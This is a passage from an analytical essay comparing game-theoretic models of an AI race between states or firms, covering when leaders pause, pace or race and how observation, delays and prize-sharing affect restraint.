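The leader's first threshold is negative, so the leader would not break a mutual pause, however mild the catastrophe. When *C* is 0.5, the follower races whatever the leader does, and the leader's best reply is to race too. Roussel and colleagues call this preemption. When *C* is 1, the leader pauses and the follower races, which they call subversion. When *C* is 2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower's best reply is to pause too, which they call safe harmony.

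Two equal states with a *C* of 1 are in the fourth situation, trust, which is the trust game again.

The payoffs for a *C* of 1 and a lead of 0.2 show how much the leader loses by holding back alone. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.50, 0.31 |
| Leader races | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.08 |

If the follower races, the leader gets a payoff of 0.50 by pausing and 0.47 by racing, so its restraint is stable. The leader's pause also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 7 percent, because only a win by the follower is then dangerous. But the follower exploits this restraint, gaining 0.04 compared with a mutual pause, while the leader loses 0.23.

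That difference makes possible a bargain that Roussel and colleagues do not discuss. If whoever wins safely gives 14 percent of the prize to the loser, then with these numbers the follower does slightly better by pausing, and the leader gets 0.67 instead of 0.50. Both are better off, provided the follower believes the leader would share the prize.

### Why a small lead can be worse than none

The two cases above do not fully show how the size of the lead matters. The table below adds a lead of 0.1 and keeps *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.2.

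| *C* | No lead | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Trust game | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 2 | Trust game | Both pause | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

With a *C* of 1, two equal states could keep a mutual pause if they trusted each other. If one moves ahead by 0.1, the pause breaks down. The follower expects to lose a careful contest and would rather gamble, while the leader is not far enough ahead to hold back while the follower gambles. The leader would still keep a mutual pause, so only the follower needs a penalty or an inducement to keep one. At a lead of 0.2, the leader can hold back alone.

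The trust game disappears at a lead of about 0.12 for every value of *W*. Beyond that lead, trust cannot produce a mutual pause that the payoffs would not produce on their own. Diplomacy based on reassurance is therefore most useful between near equals, while a state with a clear lead has to change what the follower stands to gain.

More luck in the race makes pausing easier. Raising *σ* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the *C* an equal state needs to honour a mutual pause from 1.59 to 0.76, and the *C* it needs to pause alone from 8.86 to 2.16. States take fewer risks when risk-taking has less effect on who wins, which is also the reason Armstrong and colleagues give for the effect of *μ*.

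### What the leader's restraint depends on

Roussel and colleagues present their result as a case for a moratorium on superintelligence. But in their formulas one state always builds superintelligence, even when both pause. A pause removes all the danger, and its only drawback is a worse chance of beating a rival that races. The pause they model is therefore closer to careful development, or pacing, than to abstention.

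This matters most for the leader that holds back alone. Suppose instead that it stopped completely while the follower carried on and so was certain to arrive first. With *W* at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader would get −0.15*C* by stopping and 0.62 − 0.15*C* by racing. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so the leader would race however large *C* was. In the original model, the leader holds back because it still has a 56 percent chance of arriving first with a safe system if it pauses. A leader that stopped but resumed within its catch-up time would be somewhere between these two cases.

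A lead can make a state prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause if the pause means that nobody builds superintelligence. A mutual pause has this meaning in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, where a favoured side may have this preference, called deadlock, when the danger is low. Suppose the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning, losing is as bad as winning is good, and catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing. The leader then prefers the race if the risk of catastrophe is below about 5 percent. The follower, which expects to lose, prefers the pause at any level of risk. An equal state in the same model never prefers the race.

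Roussel and colleagues use one number, 1 − *s*, for both the chance of catastrophe and the speed a racer gains. If racing carries a 30 percent risk, it also becomes twice as fast, and the leader's unilateral break threshold rises from 0.70 to 1.18, so the leader is less willing to hold back alone when the danger is greater. But if the risk doubles and the gain in speed stays the same, the threshold falls below zero and the leader pauses at any *C*. How easy this kind of restraint is therefore depends on how much speed a state would gain by accepting more risk, which nobody knows.

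The model's assumptions make mutual racing worse than a mutual pause for both states. Two racing states have the same chances of winning as two paused ones, but they run a 15 percent risk that the paused states avoid, and they gain nothing from getting the technology sooner. The model therefore helps show when states could leave a race, but it is not evidence that they would want to.

In the model, both states also know *C* and agree on it. If they disagree, the game can change. With a lead of 0.2, a leader that puts *C* at 0.5 and a follower that puts it at 3 would each race if the other raced and pause if the other paused. They would be in a trust game, although no single value of *C* produces one at that lead. Roussel and colleagues leave such disagreements to future work, along with what happens after the first arrival. They assume that the race then ends. If the loser kept building with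 fewer precautions, a careful leader that won the race would still face the catastrophe it had tried to avoid.

### When second place is worth nothing

Tan's model gives the most pessimistic answer to what a state gains by arriving first. It uses real-options theory, which treats the freedom to delay an irreversible investment as valuable in itself. A bigger possible loss is normally a reason to wait longer, but a loss that hits both states gives neither a reason to let the other go first.

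The earlier example fixed the chance of safety at 0.8, with a prize *V* of 4, a disaster *D* of 20 and a deployment cost *I* of 1. In the full model, that chance grows with the time *τ* spent on safety research, following 1 − e^(−*λτ*). Suppose, for illustration, that *λ* is 0.5 a year. Going first becomes better than coming second once the chance of safety passes 25 percent, which takes about seven months. At that point, deployment still has a 75 percent chance of ending in disaster. A state without a rival would wait until the chance of safety passed 87.5 percent, which takes a little over four years. If the two states decided together and counted the loss to both, they would wait more than five years.

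Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state survives if neither side strikes. A larger *D* therefore raises the prize needed to make a first strike worthwhile, but it has no such effect in the AGI race.

In both Tan's model and that of Roussel and colleagues, the winner can take everything and a catastrophe can harm both states. The models differ on whether fear of catastrophe can stop a leader, because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In Tan's basic model, a system deployed on a given date is equally dangerous whoever deploys it, so a state cannot make the world safer by letting its rival go first. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, a leader that pauses and still wins has prevented the catastrophe. A government deciding whether to hold back alone therefore needs to know whether its caution would affect the system that arrives first.

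A lead can also let a state be cautious in Tan's model. If a state can confirm that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it no longer has to compare deploying with coming second, and can wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself. Tan warns that knowing a rival's progress becomes dangerous near the end of the race, because a follower that sees the leader about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system.

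The other way out is to give the second state a share *S* of the prize. Going first then beats coming second only if the prize exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), where *π* is the chance of safety. With *π* at 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged, a share of 25 percent raises that threshold from 1.25 to 2.5. This is still below the *V* of 4, so the states still race. They stop when the share passes about 34 percent. Closing the "suicide region" for every possible prize requires a share of 44 percent.

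Tan also proposes making the deploying state post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. Aligning its decision with both states' interests would require collateral of 2*D*, and Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. Two rival states would also need some authority to hold the money.

The model may even understate how bad domination is. Tan describes coming second as a loss of sovereignty but gives a state that comes second to a safe system a payoff of 0, the same as if nobody had deployed. If that payoff were -1, going first would be worthwhile for any prize above 0.25, rather than only above 1.25. All of this makes the race harder to leave if the first state to arrive wins everything.

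### How large is the first-mover advantage?

Those who expect a decisive advantage argue that advanced AI could design new weapons or use cyberattacks to disable a rival's means of retaliation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might be enough if AI progress became very fast, because months could separate a roughly human-level system from a far superhuman one. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compared the only state with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

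In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that arriving first would be enough to dominate rivals. A country with very advanced AI might well dominate one that has only today's systems, but that doesn't mean it would dominate one whose AI is slightly less advanced. If capability rises in steps, a state at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but gain little over one at level 29. The advantage would then depend on the size of the lead, and a large lead may be hard to get for several reasons.

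A follower may catch up because each further advance at the frontier may cost more than the last, while the follower can learn from the leader's published models or train its own on their answers. It may also steal from the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers. They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of earlier technologies that AI was unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armed forces need large numbers of weapons, which take time to build even with better software.

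Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider none of this conclusive. AI might improve the security of the companies that build it, and it might find better algorithms so quickly that a small lead becomes a large one. They answer the second possibility much as Katzke and Futerman do, arguing that very fast progress makes control harder and that a state that loses control has no advantage. In the terms that Roussel and colleagues use, an intelligence explosion would raise *W* and lower *s* together. That weakens the case for racing, though it would do little to persuade a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control.

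A lead could also become decisive through the economy. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Two patterns recur across thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In one, the follower catches up because technology spreads and investment takes time. In the other, the gap keeps growing because wider use of AI brings experience and the profits to buy still more AI. For illustration, a 10 percent lead would be about 3 percent after five years if it shrank by a fifth each year, and about 25 percent if it grew by a fifth each year.

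The second pattern does not require AI that improves itself. But Sytsma finds that a follower can delay or prevent an advantage built through use and investment, especially if it acts while the gap is small. An advantage from AI improving AI is much harder to stop once it has started. Sytsma assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can deploy it reliably, so the results describe the value of winning safely but not the chance of doing so.

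Even a moderate reduction in the first-mover advantage can lead both states to pause. In the worked example with a lead of 0.2, a *C* of 1 and a *W* of 1, the follower raced while the leader paused. Lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the follower's threshold for joining a pause from 1.57 to 0.80, so both states pause. It also reduces the leader's unilateral break threshold from 0.70 to 0.19.

Karl Mueller's point that leaders act on what they believe about the technology also applies to *W*. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on how the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry and recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A state could do this on its own, and it would have less reason to race if it became confident that it could survive coming second.

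Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that analysts still disagree about the military advantage of a lead in AI. Some fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or make a missile defence impenetrable. Fearon doubts it, and others expect spies to erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike, even if unfounded, could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. They also point out that a state that starts a race may lose it. If coming second really is intolerable, a state has reason to avoid provoking a race it might lose.

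Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show how these doubts change the game. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then cut the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because of doubts about a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

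That is true only in the strict sense. With the revised numbers, if the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse, and it is better if there is any chance the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution against putting much weight on the exact numbers. They note that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which could make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

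Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stronger argument is that a rival's choice is not fixed, because a state that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary. In 2025 they did not think China was racing to AGI. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues, including the same two writers, still held that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

The revised payoffs determine how much influence a state would need over its rival for restraint to be the better choice. If the rival is certain to race when the state races, racing gives the state a payoff of 1. Holding back gives it an expected payoff of 3 times the chance that the rival also holds back, so restraint is better if that chance is above one in three. With the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the chance would have to be above two in three. This calculation only makes sense if the rival can see the state's choice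 before making its own, which is impossible if the two states choose once and at the same time.

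## Games over time when each side can see the other

A real race lasts for years, so each state can watch the other and change course. Repetition can make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma. If two players expect to keep meeting indefinitely and care enough about the future, each may cooperate for fear of how the other will respond later. Game theorists call the general form of this result the folk theorem. It does not apply when both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect there. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

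A superintelligence race fits neither case well. Nobody knows when it will end, but it ends for good once someone builds superintelligence, and a state that wins by breaking its restraint may never face retaliation in later rounds. Climate policy has a similar problem if a catastrophe would end the game between countries. *Catastrophe and Cooperation* (Heijnen and Dam, 2018) shows that in such a game, no folk theorem guarantees that patient countries can sustain the best joint outcome.

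### A repeated race that ends on arrival

Abraham and colleagues turn their one-shot matrix into a repeated game of this kind. In each round, two countries choose between the baseline pace and the accelerated one. AGI then arrives with a fixed probability *y*. If it arrives, the countries get the payoffs in the one-shot matrix and the game ends. If not, each collects an interim return from the AI it already has, and they play another round.

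Suppose for now that the interim return is the same at either pace. If each country had to pick one pace and keep it, repeating the game would not change the incentive to race. A country would still race against a restrained rival whenever *K*, the gain from racing alone, exceeded *c*, the harm that racing does to both.

The result changes if countries can respond to what they have seen. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both hold back until one of them races, and from then on both race for ever. A country that defects gets its better chance of winning only if AGI arrives in that same round, because its rival races from the next round on. But the defector has also made sure that AGI will bring the harm *c* whenever it arrives. Defecting therefore gains *yK* on average and costs *c*, so restraint holds if

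*c* > *yK*.

In the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma, *K* was 1.6 and *c* was 1. Mutual restraint was worth 6 to each country and mutual racing 5. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each round, defecting is worth 5 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 5.32, which is less than 6, so both countries hold back. Restraint fails if the chance is above 62.5 percent. At 70 percent, for example, defecting is worth 6.12.

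A round is best understood as the time a country needs to notice a defection and respond. Suppose AGI has a 90 percent chance of arriving within a year. Countries that can respond only once a year will race, but with the same payoffs, countries that can respond every month can sustain restraint, because the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is only about 17 percent.

The grim trigger's threat is credible in this model only because two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer added enough danger, the threat would not be credible, as in Gan's example with a 60 percent risk.

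Abraham and colleagues also hold the chance of arrival constant, although they note that it might grow as knowledge accumulates. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rising chance could undo restraint even in early rounds. Suppose both countries know that the chance will stay above 62.5 percent from some round onwards. Both will race from that round whatever has happened before, so in the previous round neither has any future cooperation to lose, and both race then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both race from the first. This does not happen in a trust game, because *c* is larger than *K* and so larger than *yK* at any value of *y*.

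Interim returns can help or hurt. Let each country earn *H* per round while both hold back and *R* while both race, and let a lone racer earn *L*. The full condition for the grim trigger is then

*c* + ((1 − *y*)/*y*)(*H* − *R*) > *yK* + (1 − *y*)(*L* − *R*).

When arrival is distant, *y* is small and the term in *H* − *R* outweighs everything else. Abraham and colleagues conclude that long-term cooperation is possible if arrival is unlikely enough in any one round and mutual restraint has a higher payoff in the meantime than mutual racing. If racing has the higher payoff in the meantime, a long wait makes restraint harder. With *y* at 10 percent and the other numbers unchanged, restraint fails if racing yields an extra 0.1 per round, whether or not the rival races too. At an extra 0.12, both countries would rather race than hold back, and the game is a deadlock. A government that sees faster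 AI progress mainly as faster economic growth might well get a higher payoff from racing.

### Stops that cannot be undone

In RAND's model, a country can always resume racing, so it can threaten to do so. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that when either of two firms stops, it stops permanently. This represents a firm that would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure before restarting. The risk comes from advancing the frontier, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, and each keeps earning profits from the technology it has built.

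At each moment, a firm continues if further progress would increase its profits at a percentage rate higher than the hazard rate, which is the rate at which disaster strikes.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the score contest, gives these rates simple values. A firm with technology *x* competes for a prize that grows as e^(0.3*x*). Its share of the prize is

e^(*γx*)/(e^(*γx*) + e^(*γz*)),

where *z* is the rival's technology and *γ* measures how strongly the shares respond to a lead. Take *γ* to be 1, and let the hazard be 0.2e^(0.4*x*) when the frontier is at *x*.

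When the firms are level, a firm that advances while its rival stands still raises its profits at a rate of 0.8, with 0.3 coming from the larger prize and 0.5 from taking a larger share. The hazard reaches 0.8 when the technology reaches 3.47, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium goes past that level. If one firm stops there, the other stops at once, because going further would raise the hazard and shrink the gain from taking more of the market.

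If one firm stops earlier, the other does not stop too. If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, their shares would stay at one half and progress would raise profits at a rate of only 0.3. The hazard reaches 0.3 at 1.01, so a joint stop there would be best for both. But if one firm stops there alone, the other can raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 against a hazard of 0.3, so it carries on to 2.34.

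Fudenberg and Koh also prove that in every equilibrium the technology advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival stayed at the starting point. In this example, that floor is 1.91. Their paper gives the formulas for the floor and the ceiling. The joint optimum, the response when one firm stops alone and the chances of disaster in the table follow from the same assumptions but are not in the paper.

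| Where the frontier stops | Technology | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 1.01 | 22% |
| Floor for any equilibrium | 1.91 | 44% |
| Rival's stop after a lone stop at 1.01 | 2.34 | 54% |
| Ceiling for any equilibrium | 3.47 | 78% |

In this example, the outcome lies at the top of the range between 1.91 and 3.47. In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Fudenberg and Koh prove that if a firm does better by stopping at the ceiling than by stopping first at any earlier point, both firms stop exactly at the ceiling in every equilibrium. The example meets this condition with a discount rate of 0.1. Stopping together at 1.01 would be worth about 5.3 to each firm, compared with 3.6 for stopping together at the ceiling. A firm that stops alone at 1.01 gets 1.9, while its rival gets 7.1. These payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each firm can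 see everything the other does.

Competition for market share accounts for the whole difference between 22 and 78 percent. If *γ* were zero, so that each firm always had half the market, the ceiling would fall to 1.01, the joint optimum. At a *γ* of 0.5, the ceiling is 2.53 and the chance of disaster is 58 percent.

Very strong competition can instead lead both firms to stop before the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh consider an equilibrium in which one firm stops first, choosing its best moment knowing how the other will respond. Once *γ* passes about 1.8, that firm stops before the ceiling. The other continues but also stops short of it, because a firm that is far ahead already has most of the market and gains little by going further. By stopping early, the first firm shortens the dangerous period. Its restraint holds without any agreement, but it leaves most of the market to its rival.

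### Speeds that can change

A government that closes its laboratories can usually reopen them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, is closer to that situation because each firm can set its speed anywhere from zero to one and change it at any time. Fudenberg and Koh also add a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research can handle, which rises at a steady speed *g* below one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard that does not fall as the firm moves further above. Unlike a stop in *Racing to Ruin*, a pause above the threshold leaves both firms in danger until safety research catches up.

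A firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate *α* and fall with its rival's at a lower rate *β*. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*, and racing means advancing at speed one. Because the hazard may grow during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a permanent race from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does.

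In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each firm's choice depends on the current levels of capability and safety but not on how the firms reached them. In one such equilibrium, the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and when the firms are level on the threshold, both pace. If one firm tries to break away from a tie, its rival races too, so the first firm risks disaster without gaining a lasting lead.

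Which equilibria exist depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs. The last column uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but no lasting pacing from a tie on the threshold | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing in every situation | Above 1.0 |

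The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that both race with two that both pace. Racing adds 1 − *g* to each firm's speed. A firm's own extra progress raises its profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α*, and its rival's extra progress lowers that growth by (1 − *g*)*β*. If the difference exceeds the effective hazard, mutual racing is worth more than mutual pacing, and neither firm will settle for pacing. Either can secure at least the value of a mutual race by racing forever from the tie. It then sets the frontier, so the danger is the same whatever its rival does, and a slower rival only raises its profits.

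The upper cutoff comes from comparing a leader that races with one that slows down while its rival keeps racing. The slower leader gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth. Because the rival advances either way, the leader's only gain is a period without danger, so slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds the full (1 − *g*)*α*.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a discount rate *r* of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9. If the firms start tied on the threshold, permanent pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 0.40 to each firm, in units of its initial profit flow, and permanent racing is worth 1/(*r* − *α* + *β* + 0.9) = 0.345. Both firms would prefer to pace, but pacing and racing are both equilibria.

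Suppose one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's gain depends on what the follower does next.

| Leader's choice | Follower after catching up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Never catches up | 0.345 |
| Pace until caught | Goes on racing, so the leader races too | 0.340 |
| Pace until caught | Joins in pacing | 0.370 |

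A leader that is sure its rival will never slow down does better by racing, although the difference between 0.345 and 0.340 is small. If the rival will join in, slowing down is worth more to the leader than racing. Whether caution is the leader's best reply therefore depends on the follower, as in a trust game.

The larger the lead, the more the leader loses by slowing, because it gives up the whole lead before the two firms start pacing together. With these numbers, pacing at once is better than racing forever only if the lead is less than about 0.29, even when the follower is sure to join in. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, a larger lead made a pause easier, because the leader could pause and keep most of its advantage. Here the follower catches up completely, and being level is worth less than being ahead.

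If the danger is great enough, a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that always races. At a constant hazard of 1.5, a permanent race is worth 0.286, while a leader with a lead of 0.1 gets 0.307 by slowing down until the follower draws level and only then racing. Racing in every situation is therefore no longer an equilibrium. But this unilateral restraint is brief, because slowing down reduces the danger only until the follower catches up and starts setting the frontier itself.

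When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer mutual racing, so the game is a deadlock and neither wants to exit the race. Above that cutoff, both prefer mutual pacing, and mutual pacing is always an equilibrium. Full observation and instant response therefore remove the prisoner's dilemma at every level of hazard, because there is no case in which both firms prefer mutual pacing but racing is the only equilibrium.

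In *Racing to Ruin*, firms still race even when they can see each other's moves, most likely because a firm that stops can never restart. It cannot respond if a rival continues, so stopping early encourages the rival to keep going and take the market. A firm that can resume at full speed can risk slowing down first. A state that dismantles its chip factories or breaks up its research teams to show good faith may therefore make its restraint easier to exploit than a state that pauses but stays ready to restart.

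Fudenberg and Koh also find that a higher hazard, faster safety progress and greater patience favour pacing, although patience makes no difference when the hazard is constant. If the hazard is constant at 0.9 and *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper cutoff falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and a leader gains by slowing even against a committed racer. But when the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive even if safety advances almost as fast as capability.

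### When threats can depend on the past

Markov strategies rule out the grim trigger because a firm that looks only at the present situation cannot punish a past offence. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also study all subgame-perfect equilibria, in which strategies can depend on everything that has happened.

For firms that start level on the threshold, memory does not change the lower cutoff if the hazard above the threshold never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. Permanent joint pacing is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if each firm gets at least as much from pacing as from a mutual race at every level of capability it will reach. A grim trigger is enough to sustain it, and the threat is credible because the limit on the hazard ensures that racing is always the best reply to a rival that races. In the example, a constant hazard of 0.9 stays within this limit. A hazard that rises without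 bound does not, even if its effective value is also 0.9, although the Markov pacing equilibrium still exists in that case. The result holds whenever a firm's own progress raises its profits by at least a fixed proportion and its rival's progress never raises them, not just for the exponential profits of the main model.

When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, threats might be expected to rescue pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that they cannot if firms discount the future heavily enough. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium from a tie on the threshold is then a permanent race, provided that

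*r* + effective hazard > (*α*² + *β*²)/(*α* − *β*).

With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the right-hand side is 5. A discount rate of 3 and a hazard below 0.5 are well below that, so the theorem does not rule out other equilibria in the example. The condition is needed because more patient firms might gain by letting one of them build a lead.

At higher levels of danger, the possible equilibria are too numerous to list, but there is a limit on how dangerous any of them can be. If a firm pauses, its rival sets the frontier alone. A disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the rival has its own reason to let safety catch up, which guarantees the paused firm a certain payoff. Knowing that, the other firm can secure a better payoff by pausing earlier, and repeating this step raises the guarantee further. An equilibrium with too high a chance of disaster would give a firm less than this guaranteed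 minimum, so it cannot exist. The proof requires *r* to be above *α* and *g* to be above one half, which the example just misses.

This gives limited protection to a firm that holds back alone. It requires only that the rival wants to survive and sees the danger accurately, so it works without the rival's goodwill or a promise. If the rival thinks the danger is much smaller than it is, the protection disappears.

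The equilibrium that is best for the firms may not be the safest. When the hazard is constant and lies between the cutoffs, and *r* plus the hazard is below *α*, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which both firms do better than they would by pacing. The firms take delayed turns at risky development, and each tolerates the other's turn because its own will come. Two governments that have learned to cooperate could likewise agree to share out the risks instead of avoiding them.

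### What would have to hold for states

Fudenberg and Koh's two models apply to the United States and China to the extent that the two states share several features of the firms in those models.

Most importantly, neither firm ever wins. A lead brings higher profits while it lasts, but the follower stays in business and can always catch up if the leader slows down. That fits a rivalry in which advantage is a matter of degree, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, but not a race in which the first state to build superintelligence can prevent its rival from ever building its own. Near the end of such a race, even a short burst of speed could be decisive, and racing in response would come too late. RAND's condition *c* > *yK* is then a better guide, because it includes the chance that the race ends before the rival can respond.

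Both firms also have the same top speed, so a firm that breaks away from a tie cannot build a lead once its rival responds. A state with far more computing power could pull away even from a rival that responded immediately, so the weaker state's threat to respond would deter it less. The stronger state might still hold back, but because it feared disaster rather than the weaker state's response.

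States may also care more than firms about relative power. Suppose each state therefore values its own progress more and suffers more from its rival's, which adds 2 to both *α* and *β*. In the example, *α* becomes 4 and *β* becomes 3. The lower cutoff stays at 0.5, since it depends only on the difference between them, but the upper one doubles from 1.0 to 2.0. Mutual pacing is possible at the same levels of danger as before, but slowing down alone against a rival that keeps racing becomes harder. If each state instead only fears its rival's progress more, *β* rises and *α* does not, so the lower cutoff falls because a mutual race is worse for both. Fear of the rival makes mutual pacing harder only if it also makes a state value its own progress more.

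Each government would also have to control the speed of its own firms. Both governments would have to see each other's capabilities as they develop and agree on where the safety threshold lies. In the equilibrium with pacing, a state that places the threshold higher than its rival will look like a defector even though it believes it is keeping to the safe path. Pacing is also harder when each state is slow to see what the other is doing or doubts that the other would ever stop.

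### Waiting to learn

States in a race with a finish line can still show restraint if waiting makes the technology safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that compete to be first to successfully deploy an AI weapon or any other use of AI that brings a strategic advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, visible to both, and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, or it can deploy a more or less powerful version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, deployment is safe and certain to work.

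The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives each state −1. Enmity, *e*, is always below 1, so losing is never as bad as disaster. If two evenly matched states both wait for full mastery, each is equally likely to win and expects −*e*/2. Suppose a cautious early deployment has a probability *w* of ending the race, including a probability *d* of ending it in disaster. Deploying early raises the state's expected payoff by *w* × *e*/2 because it reduces the chance of losing, and lowers it by *d* because it might cause a disaster. Waiting is therefore at least as good when *w* × *e* is no more than 2*d*. If *w* is 10 percent and *d* is 1 percent, both states can wait for mastery when enmity is 0.2 or less. Neither needs to threaten the other, because each finds the expected outcome of waiting tolerable enough not to risk it by deploying early.

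When enmity is higher, the state that is behind becomes the main danger. If its early version has a reasonable chance of success, it may deploy at the limit of its knowledge, since it expects to lose by waiting. The leader may then take more risk to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower catches up, both may become more careful, because each has a fair chance of winning with a safer version. A follower waits if it has little chance of success even by cutting corners on safety. The danger therefore peaks when the follower is capable but still behind. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might sometimes make the world safer by helping it catch up. They add that reducing enmity may work better, since in their model less enmity never increases the risk.

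Safety research has a less reliable effect. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, the follower holds back as long as its most powerful available version has more than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Below that, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can. An improvement that brings the risk just under 17 percent therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lower hazard also favours racing, but faster progress on safety favours pacing, because it shortens the wait and reduces what a state gives up by holding back.

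## Hidden progress and doubts about the rival

In the previous section's models, each player sees its rival's actions immediately. A government is more likely to find out late, and it may doubt that its rival would ever stop. The later parts of *Racing to Ruin*, which again model two firms, add first the delay and then the doubt.

### Stopping before the rival knows

Suppose that when one firm stops for good, its rival learns of it after a random delay. The news is always true and arrives at rate *ω*, so the average delay is 1/*ω*. Until it arrives, the firm that stopped loses some of its profits to its rival, which keeps improving, and still faces the danger because the frontier is still moving.

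In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm's profits rise at rate *α* = 0.5 as its own technology advances and fall at rate *β* = 0.25 as its rival's does. The discount rate *r* is 0.1. The hazard *h* is 1 while either firm is advancing, so a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster ends it. At that level of danger, each firm would stop immediately if it saw the other stop.

A permanent race is worth 1/(*r* + *h* − *α* + *β*) = 1.18 to each firm, in units of its current profits, and stopping together is worth 1/*r* = 10. A firm that stops first gets

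*V*₀ + (10 − *V*₀) × *ω*/(*ω* + *r* + *h* + *β*),

where *V*₀ = 1/(*r* + *h* + *β*) = 0.74 is its payoff if the news never arrives. The table compares this with the payoff from stopping second, which means racing on beside a rival that has already stopped until the news comes.

| Average delay | Stop first | Stop second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |

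If the average delay is longer than 15, stopping first is worth less than racing. Racing forever, which makes disaster certain, is then an equilibrium, though stopping together is one too. In general, a firm gains by stopping first only if news arrives at a rate of at least *rα*/(*h* − *α* + *β*). This minimum rate is higher if firms are more impatient or gain more from their own progress, and lower if the technology is more dangerous.

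With a delay of 15, the news has only one chance in 16 of arriving before the disaster. Stopping first is still as good as racing, because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race. But this depends on the firms' patience. If *r* were 0.5 and *h* were 0.6, a permanent race would still be worth 1.18, but a joint stop would be worth only 2, and the longest tolerable delay would fall from 15 to 1.4.

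With faster news than this, every equilibrium in the example ends the race in finite time. Each firm would still rather stop second, however, so both may hold out for a while in the hope that the other gives way. Faster news limits this delay by reducing the reward for holding out, while the danger of racing on together stays the same. Once news is fast enough, Fudenberg and Koh can put a limit on how far the frontier is expected to overshoot the ceiling that applies when news is instant. In the example, where the ceiling is the starting point, the expected overshoot is at most

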